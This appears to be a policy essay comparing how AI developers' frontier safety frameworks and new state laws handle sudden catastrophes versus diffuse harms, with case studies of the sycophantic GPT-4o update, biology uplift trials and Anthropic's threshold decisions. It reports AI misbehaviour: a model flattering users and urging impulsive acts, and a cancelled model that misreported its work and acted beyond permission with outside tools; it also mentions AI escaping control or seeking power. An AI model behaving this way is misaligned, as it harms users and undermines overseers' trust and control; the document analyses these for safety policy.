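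NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* uses a risk score in place of a capability threshold and matches the level of oversight to each model's score. A model rated MR4 needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from the leader of a business unit, while one rated MR5 needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. According to METR, the score depends on the model's intended use and autonomy as well as its capabilities. This is still a conditional promise, but at these two levels it guarantees closer review rather than a particular safeguard.

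### Three diffuse harms against OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI's framework doesn't apply its five criteria to bias, false information or emotional dependence. If one does apply them, these harms fail to meet them for different reasons, and several results depend on whether one judges each small harm separately or all of them together.

A model that ranks job applicants with foreign-sounding names slightly too low has a plausible causal path to harm, but whether the harm is severe depends on how many years are counted. Suppose, with invented figures, that hiring tools built on one model cost two million people a year $10,000 each in lost pay. The damage would be $20 billion a year, or $200 billion after ten years. OpenAI's definition has no time limit, so the harm could eventually count as severe.

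It is unclear whether bias in ranking job applicants meets OpenAI's measurability criterion. A tester can submit identical applications under different names and compare the rankings, but this measures what the model tends to do, and OpenAI asks for tests of capability. Employers discriminated long before 2021, which counts against the harm being net new. It might still qualify because of its scale, since one model used by thousands of employers could reject the same applicant everywhere, which no single prejudiced manager could do. The harm most clearly fails the last criterion, that it be instantaneous or irremediable, because the total builds up slowly and employers can correct the rankings, reconsider applicants and pay compensation.

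False information about medicines could plausibly kill someone, and enough wrong answers could kill thousands of people. Testers can check answers against medical references, but a capability threshold would work badly. If models make fewer mistakes as they become more capable, the weaker model is the one to hold back. The harm is also hard to count as net new, because people could already get bad medical advice from websites and friends in 2021.

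The criterion about speed and remedy is harder to apply. Each death is irreversible, but the developer could prevent the thousandth by correcting the model after the first. OpenAI applies the criterion to "the outcome". The harm meets it if the outcome is one person's death, but probably doesn't if the outcome is the total number of deaths. An engineered epidemic raises this difficulty less, because one release could make thousands of deaths unavoidable.

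**Emotional dependence** has the best claim to be a net new harm. Simpler chatbots existed in 2021, but none could hold a fluent, personal conversation with millions of people at any hour for almost nothing. Constant flattery could plausibly lead to isolation and crisis, and across 100 million users even a rare effect could injure thousands. Measurability is the criterion this harm meets least well. It may take months to develop and depends on the rest of the user's life, so a pre-release test of the model's capabilities may not closely track it. The harm is also not instantaneous, and friends, doctors or a change to the model might still help many users before they come to serious harm.

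### The case as a single argument

No developer sets out the whole case for this division in one place. Put together, the reasons form this argument:

1. The catastrophes that frameworks cover would happen as discrete events, while diffuse harms build up from many small ones.
2. These catastrophes depend on capabilities that developers can measure before release, while diffuse harms depend more on how a model behaves and who uses it.
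3. Developers have safeguards that can substantially reduce catastrophic risk, while much of the protection against diffuse harms must come from people closer to the users.
4. A catastrophe would leave no time to react, while people can notice a diffuse harm and correct it.
5. Developers should therefore commit to safeguards in advance for catastrophes, and deal with diffuse harms through monitoring and response.

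Developers state premises 1 and 4 most openly. Meta excludes harms that unfold gradually, and the Forum emphasises the lack of time to respond. Google cites the "lower velocity" of harm from manipulation as a reason not to require very costly security. OpenAI's legal framework refers to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". A chatbot that contributed to 500 separate deaths in a year would not meet this criterion, because the deaths would not arise from a single incident.

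On premise 2, critics sometimes attribute claims to developers that the developers have not made in writing. OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be measurable, but this does not mean it thinks nobody can measure bias or emotional harm. Microsoft says it measures risks across all its AI technologies, including those outside its frontier framework. Meta promises to test whether its models follow its published rules of behaviour, including those on honesty, and to publish the results. Microsoft and Meta evidently think they can measure some of what their thresholds leave out.

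OpenAI's wording on persuasion lends itself to the critics' reading. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the company said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not name the unmet criterion in that sentence. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing, though he agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a society-wide response.

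Premise 3 has the least support in the published criteria. Neither OpenAI's five criteria nor the Forum's four features include whether a safeguard would work. Microsoft comes closest to addressing this when it says that companies using its models will probably need to do more about bias themselves. The premise follows mainly from how an if-then commitment works, since a developer gains little by promising a safeguard that barely reduces the risk.

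A severity cut-off would exclude many diffuse harms even if premises 2, 3 and 4 were all wrong about them. If a perfect test showed that a new hiring model would unfairly reject 500 people in its first year, and the developer could prevent this by delaying release for a week to add a safeguard, an if-then commitment would work very well. OpenAI's framework would still not cover the harm, because 500 unfair rejections are far below its cut-off for severe harm. The cut-off reflects a decision about priorities, which better measurement wouldn't change. The numbered argument matters for diffuse harms whose total is large enough to pass the cut-off, and for companies willing to set a lower one, as Google has begun to do with its thresholds for significant but not severe harm.

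## Sudden disasters and harms that add up

Much of the developers' case depends on timing. They expect a catastrophe to strike as a single event, too fast for anyone to react, and a diffuse harm to build up slowly enough for people to notice and correct it. But a single event can leave people time to react, and a harm that builds up over many events can still move too fast for them to do so.

An oil refinery explosion is a discrete event, meaning one occurrence with a date and an identifiable cause. Smoke from the same refinery might kill more people over thirty years, but nobody could trace those deaths to a particular day. The explosion also leaves no time to react, whereas a slow fire in one storage tank, also a discrete event, might leave several hours. An engineered epidemic could kill people for two years and still leave no time to react if it had spread too far to contain by the time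 doctors recognised it. For prevention, the important factor is how soon the harm becomes unavoidable, however long it then lasts.

### How the law defines a catastrophe

California and New York have both passed laws that address harm from a single event. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise "from a single incident," according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did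 it; or escape the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same numbers, causes and single-incident wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

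Earlier versions of both laws left more room for harms that add up. An earlier draft of SB 53 set a higher threshold, at more than 100 people, but it also counted damage from a "scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A fraud that ran for months could have qualified. New York's first version, summarised in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, referred to 100 or more people harmed through a developer's use, storage or release of a model, and a release can last for years. The final versions of both laws require fewer victims but define more narrowly how the harm must happen.

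Neither law defines "incident". Suppose a company sends a faulty chatbot update to hundreds of millions of people at once, and 60 of them die because of it over the following months. A lawyer could argue that the update was a single incident. The case would probably still fail, because the listed causes don't include flattering a lonely person or giving wrong advice about medicines.

Sudden harms can fall outside the definition too. New York does not count a fall in share prices as property damage, so a cyberattack that caused a stock market crash could wipe out a trillion dollars in an afternoon and still not qualify if it damaged nothing else. The Frontier Model Forum gives such a crash as an example of a catastrophe that developers might plan for. It also cites a looser definition from FEMA, the American emergency agency, which sets no minimum number of victims and includes severe disruption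 to "national morale" and "government functions". A long campaign of false information might damage both, although FEMA's definition still refers to an "incident", which suggests a single event.

Lawmakers and developers divide up the risks in similar ways partly because they have copied each other, so these laws aren't fully independent support for the developers' approach. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, and then required large developers to have one. Developers now repeat the law's definition of catastrophic risk in their compliance documents. California has arranged to review each year which models and companies the law should cover, but the review doesn't include that definition.

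### Two ways for harm to grow

An obvious objection to the idea of a sudden catastrophe is that AI capabilities usually improve gradually. A model doesn't go overnight from knowing nothing about pathogens to coaching a novice through making a biological weapon, so it is unclear why the danger should jump at a particular level.

A gradual improvement in ability can produce a sharp rise in harm. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that making a weapon takes ten steps, that a novice using the model has the same chance, *p*, of getting each one right, and that a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of completing all ten is then *p*¹⁰. Suppose also that another harm, such as unhealthy dependence on a companion app, grows in a straight line, affecting 1,000 more people for every percentage point increase in *p*.

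| Ability (chance of getting each step right) | Chance that the attack succeeds | People harmed by the app |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 50,000 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 70,000 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 80,000 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 90,000 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the chance of a successful attack rises more than 350-fold, while the number of people the app harms does not even double. A developer has good reason to put a capability threshold for attacks at around 80%, where the curve passes the 10% in Karnofsky's illustration, because most of the danger lies above that point. The app has no such point, and a developer that required safeguards only from 80% would leave 79,000 people unprotected at 79%. It would do better to reduce the app's harm at every level.

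Because ability improves gradually, the developer can also set a useful alert threshold. If ability jumped from 50% to 90% between two tests, no safety margin would help.

Where the sharp rise occurs in this example depends on the assumptions. If the novice can try each step three times, a 50% chance per try becomes an 87.5% chance per step, and the attack succeeds 26% of the time instead of 0.1%. The curve is still steep, but the steep part now comes at much lower success rates per try. A developer could therefore be right to expect a sudden jump in danger but still set the threshold at 80%, which would be far too late.

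Diffuse harms do not always grow steadily either. A company can change a chatbot's behaviour for hundreds of millions of people in a day, so the number of people exposed can jump even if the effect on each person is small.

### What expected harm leaves out

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is:

1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 a year.

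Now suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users and harms 0.01% of them. It reaches:

0.0001 × 1,000,000,000 = 100,000 people a week.

One result counts deaths and the other counts people affected in some way. If the chatbot harms the same 100,000 people all year, it would have to kill one in 100 of them to match the 1,000 expected deaths. If it harms a different 100,000 every week, or 5.2 million people a year, one death per 5,200 people would be enough. As with the dollar figures earlier, averages alone give no reason to put the catastrophe first.

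The averages don't show how much people can learn before it is too late. If the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, there is a 99% chance that it won't happen in the first ten years. A company that waited for evidence would probably see a decade without a disaster, and would learn almost nothing from it about whether the true risk was 1 in 1,000 or zero. The chatbot, by contrast, produces 100,000 cases in its first week, so someone who looks for them can count them, change the model and count again.

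This is the best part of the developers' argument about timing, and it doesn't depend on catastrophes being worse in total. But the 1-in-1,000 figure has to come from judgement, and if the real chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected deaths would fall from 1,000 a year to 10. The catastrophe estimate is much less certain than the chatbot estimate, yet developers base far more expensive precautions on it.

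### Why some safeguards need a head start

If a disaster would leave no time to react, the safeguards against it must be in place beforehand. A developer could meet that requirement without an if-then commitment by putting every safeguard in place today. But safeguards are expensive, which is the reason to wait until a model approaches a threshold.

Karnofsky's examples of safeguards hard enough to justify an if-then commitment include reliable refusals, secure weights, and a plan for detecting or countering a model that seeks power against its developer's wishes. A developer can't put any of these in place in the week it discovers that it needs them, but it can adopt a quick, cheap measure without a trigger. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a trigger keeps developers from spending on safeguards too early or adopting them too late.

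Reacting to a harm is good enough if people can build an effective response after the first warning and before the harm becomes very large. Karnofsky's example of fraud, in which banks improve their detection after the first scams, illustrates this.

The total harm from a new kind of fraud can depend heavily on how quickly banks stop it. Suppose a hypothetical fraud costs $10 million in its first month and the monthly losses double every three months. If banks need six months to stop it, the total loss is about $115 million. If they need two years, it is about $9.8 billion, close to the $10 billion at which Karnofsky begins to consider setting a threshold for a threat. The technology and the gradual start are the same in both cases.

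Banks are also unusually good at reacting. They can see the losses in their accounts, they often bear part of them, and they already employ people to fight fraud. But an applicant whom a biased hiring model ranks too low usually never learns why the employer didn't call, and a teenager who has come to depend on a chatbot may not think anything is wrong. To say that people can correct a diffuse harm, one has to know who would act and what would prompt them.

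The laws in California and New York define catastrophes as single incidents, but they require reporting as well as prevention. California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, and New York gives them 72 hours. Even one injury must be reported if it resulted from losing control of a model. Small incidents can warn of large ones, so it makes sense to watch for early signs of sudden risks while preparing for them.

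### Slow harms that may be impossible to reverse

Some researchers reject the idea that slow harms are correctable. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which an advanced AI system abruptly causes a disaster, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms such as manipulation, security failures and economic disruption gradually weaken a society. A further shock, which a healthier society might have survived, then causes an irreversible collapse.

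This account complicates the division between sudden and gradual harm, because the catastrophe has both sudden and gradual causes. If the same cyberattack hit the power grids of two countries, more people would die in the one where years of false information had taught them to distrust official instructions about where to find water and heating. A framework that covers cyberattacks but not misinformation would address only one of the causes of those deaths.

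In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that might happen without a final shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI gradually takes over these roles, people lose much of their influence, even if no AI system attacks anyone. Each firm or government that replaces people may be acting sensibly, since it would otherwise fall behind its rivals. By the time most people object, they may no longer have the bargaining power to change course.

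Developers can reasonably reply that a capability threshold would be a poor tool for either problem. No single ability marks the point at which a society becomes fragile or its workers lose their influence. A company that held back one model would also do little to stop a process that involves every employer, government and rival developer. Taxes, labour law, election rules and competition policy seem more likely to help.

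But this reply supports only the claim that thresholds fit such harms badly, not the claim that people will be able to notice the harms and correct them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, noticing would not be enough, because the people who noticed could lack the power to act.

It is very uncertain how likely any of this is. Both papers rely on scenarios and general features of society, and neither measures a slide towards collapse. Societies have also recovered from long periods of bad information and weak institutions. Still, the threat models for sudden catastrophes rest on scenarios too, so it would be inconsistent to accept one set and dismiss the other merely for being speculative. Scenarios of slow collapse give a reason to check whether each gradual harm would become harder to reverse the longer it went on.

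### Risk creep

The risk of a sudden catastrophe can also grow in small steps. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep," in which several models each add too little risk to cross a threshold on their own, but the increases compound.

Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of making a weapon with existing tools, and each new model raises that chance by a fifth over the best model before it. The developers allow no model to add more than 3 percentage points. The first model adds 0.4 points and the tenth adds about 2.1, so all ten pass, even though together they raise the novice's chance of success to about 12%.

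A fixed baseline solves this problem. If the developers compared every model with the original 2%, the sixth model would break the rule. OpenAI and Google use fixed baselines, as described earlier. The Forum reported in June 2025 that Anthropic compared its models' risk before safeguards with a 2023 baseline. It also reported that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with other tools already available, and that Meta and Microsoft counted other AI models among those tools. That approach leaves more room for risk creep.

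The Forum also warns that a developer that keeps to a fixed baseline could fall behind less careful rivals, and might be unable to keep this up unless the whole industry adopted common standards. The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the rest of the industry and share enough information about their safeguards to allow comparison. This would stop a race to the bottom among those who took part, but it would let them all keep weak safeguards if that was where they started.

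Risk creep weakens the contrast between the two groups of harms, because the disaster is sudden but the danger builds up gradually. The case for thresholds still holds, because a developer that measures from a fixed point can set a limit on the accumulated risk and refuse to pass it.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In 2025, OpenAI had to notice and correct a diffuse harm caused by an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

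OpenAI trains its models partly by giving higher scores to better answers. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main scoring system, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The automated tests had good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company was researching emotional reliance. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

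The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less forgiving account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. The reporters also note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. On either account, someone at OpenAI had doubts before the release, and a suitable test was possible.

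Vocal users complained as soon as the update was out, and by Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI was able to reverse the update roughly five days after the release began, which would not be possible with an epidemic.

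The underlying problem lasted much longer. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. But the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than the one before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. Users did not get a less flattering default model until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, more than three months after the withdrawal. Experts had warned in May that there was no easy fix and that a full solution would require companies to change how they develop and train models (Fortune, 2025).

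Some paying users missed GPT-4o's warmth, so OpenAI brought it back for them. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT only on February 13, 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Of the 800 million weekly users reported in the Times investigation, 0.1% would be 800,000 people. OpenAI said its newer models now had the improvements that GPT-4o's users had asked for. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a Wall Street Journal report that company officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

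OpenAI had as much trouble noticing the harm as reacting to it. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases were not all connected with the April update, and they can't show how many crises the chatbot caused, since some of the people might have become ill anyway. But although OpenAI could restore an old model, doing so would not undo the harm already done to someone's health.

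OpenAI had earlier warnings. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research there, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This counts against the view that developers must wait for such harms to emerge because nobody can anticipate them.

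OpenAI also had a commercial reason to react slowly. In the trial before release, users were more likely to return each day to the version that flattered them. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says it tracks whether people come back because this shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. That may be true, but flattery can still bring a chatbot company more customers, unlike the fraud in Karnofsky's example, which costs banks money.

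### Letting behaviour block a release

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to change its release process. The safety tests that could block a release had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while tests for false statements and deception had been used more to track progress. The company said it would now treat false statements, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a release. It would act on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even if the users in a trial were happy.

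This is close to an if-then commitment, but based on a propensity instead of a capability. It is looser than the commitments in the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI specified neither a level of sycophancy that would block a release nor a safeguard that would allow one. But the company accepted that it could hold a model back over a harm it could not measure exactly. Such a rule would have given more weight to the concerns testers raised in April.

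In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model's behaviour had become worse, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The model was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily.

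The decision fits the promise of 2025, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but argues that a private business should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The cancellation is better evidence for some behaviour problems than for others. A tester can give a model a task and check afterwards whether it lied about the work or exceeded its instructions. Emotional dependence is harder to check this way because it develops slowly.

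## How well catastrophic capabilities can be measured

Developers argue that they can measure the capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe before they release a model. But in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each tightened the safeguards on a new model because of its abilities in biology, without knowing whether the model had crossed the capability threshold.

### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets the threshold for these protections at a model's ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out.

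Anthropic's policy required it to apply the stricter protections to models that had reached the threshold and to any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. A company that follows this rule can't delay the protections because it is unsure how capable a model is.

The evidence came from question sets, computer tasks, probing by outside experts and a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, according to Anthropic's *System card* (2025). In that trial, Opus 4 improved people's results 2.53-fold and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Some of the outside experts also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not come near the threshold.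 It said it might remove the extra protections from Opus 4 if further testing showed that this model was also below the threshold, but nine months later it was still improving those protections.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company would treat the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

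Whether the models outperformed humans depended on the test and on which human score they were compared with. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40%, including GPT-4o, which was more than a year old. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory instructions, ChatGPT agent scored higher than any earlier model but below the median expert's 42%. On a third set, about know-how that scientists rarely write down, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

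OpenAI also asked seven experts to work with the system for three to five hours each. They found its knowledge close to a specialist's. But they said inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, and that some of its mistakes could delay a semi-experienced person by months. None of these tests involved novices, although the threshold concerns what a novice could do with the system's help.

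In the end OpenAI relied partly on the trend across its models. Its previous models were already on the cusp of the High threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it, even if each looked minor. This is a sensible response to risk creep, but it is a judgement about the trend rather than a measurement of a single model's capabilities.

The cybersecurity results from the same set of tests were much clearer. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent more than 100 hacking challenges and had it attack a simulated network modelled on a small online retailer. It did about as well as earlier models on the challenges, and no model got far into the retailer's network unaided. OpenAI rated the system's cybersecurity capability below High. The result was easy to interpret because the model failed, as is the case with any proxy test.

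Later models have not settled the question in biology. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating for the same reason, again without definitive evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was "treating" its updated GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, which left open whether they had crossed either threshold. Anthropic found in a 2026 trial that biologists with doctorates made better plans with its models than with the internet alone, but reviewers judged even the best plans not fully workable.

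### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which describes it as the largest of its kind. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus, using harmless stand-ins. They received safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks.

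The study randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five people in the internet group did so, and four in the AI group.

Novices gain far more from AI on written questions and computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology questions and computer tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

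| What people did | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Kept cells growing in the laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Average accuracy on questions and computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | over 17% |
| Score on virology troubleshooting questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% |

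Zhang and colleagues describe the overall gain as 4.16 times greater accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio. In percentages, the gain is closer to 3.4 times. Their study was also only partly randomised. They assigned the 47 participants with a technical background at random, but the other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

The two studies used largely the same generation of models, so model differences can't explain much of the gap. The gap probably exists because laboratory work depends on things that a question set leaves out. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a careful hand movement from a video than from a written description. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph to the models, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

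Novices may also judge a model's answers poorly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored novices who used them. An expert can often tell a model's right answer from a wrong one, but a beginner may spend a week following the wrong one.

The laboratory result does not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

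A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves. For the three core tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the true rate with AI could lie anywhere between:

6.6% × 0.24 ≈ 1.6% and 6.6% × 2.62 ≈ 17.3%.

Karnofsky's illustrative threshold, a 10% chance of success, falls inside that range. The tasks were also easier than a real attack in some ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. So even with 153 people and eight weeks, the researchers could not have said whether the models were above or below a 10% threshold.

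The trial was still informative because most experts had expected a bigger effect. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. They also said that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, they would expect human-caused outbreaks to be twice as likely. A company could use such an estimate to choose a threshold, although it rests on opinion rather than a record of outbreaks.

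The larger problem is that such trials are slow. One of the organisers, writing for METR (2026), counted four new frontier models released while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The organiser suggests running such trials about every six months to check whether the quick tests can be trusted. This would work only if a company could still tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

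### What Anthropic changed, and why

Anthropic reached a similar view of its own thresholds in February 2026, when it published version 3 of its policy and wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). It gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not show that the risk was either low or high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, hoping to settle the question, but those results were ambiguous too.

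Anthropic could handle this uncertainty for its own models by applying the safeguards anyway. But it had also hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. A company that can't rule out a dangerous capability has good reason to be careful, but that uncertainty is a poor argument for making its competitors take the same precautions.

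The new version gives thresholds a smaller role. Alongside its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic publishes a list of its own safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report covering a model's abilities, how people could misuse them, and the safeguards, all assessed together. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to specify safeguards for two levels beyond its current models and now does so only for the next one.

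Measurement explains only part of this. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements alone, and better tests would not have removed either problem. But Anthropic had created the first policy built on thresholds and had a strong interest in showing that they work. After two and a half years, it concluded that the science of testing was often not good enough to determine when a model had crossed one.

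### Meeting a threshold in advance

Version 3 also changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old policy had a level for a model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. According to Williams and Freund, the company replaced that level and the one above it with a single threshold for a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

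The wording changed again in July. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a company-wide speed-up now counts if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI automation is plausibly the cause, rather than something like extra computing power.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. The announcement was in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2,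 did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the announcement to investors was about where the company's research is going, not about that one model.

METR had published its own assessment five days before the filing. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, almost exactly the level in the policy. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and dropped to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised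 by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that guess is right and the pace has doubled, AI's contribution alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. Whether that meets the threshold depends on whether AI has to cause the whole doubling or just most of it.

The baseline is a further difficulty, because METR compared the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to a time before AI was contributing much. If AI was already helping a good deal by 2025, METR's comparison would show a smaller speed-up than the policy's. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the evidence and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

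Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it might help other developers. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled the disagreement.

METR had also found problems with Anthropic's earlier assessments. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report had drawn on a survey about how people used the company's models, and METR thought the survey's size and wording made it very weak evidence. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's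 July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

There is a good case for acting on a forecast here. If Anthropic waited until progress had clearly doubled, it would have less time to prepare, and the faster pace would use up that time more quickly. But a forecast doesn't measure whether progress has doubled. It is also easier for a company to declare a threshold early when doing so requires little of it. In version 3, Anthropic's own commitment on reaching this threshold was to pursue the relevant goals on its public list, and it no longer had to prepare a detailed case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

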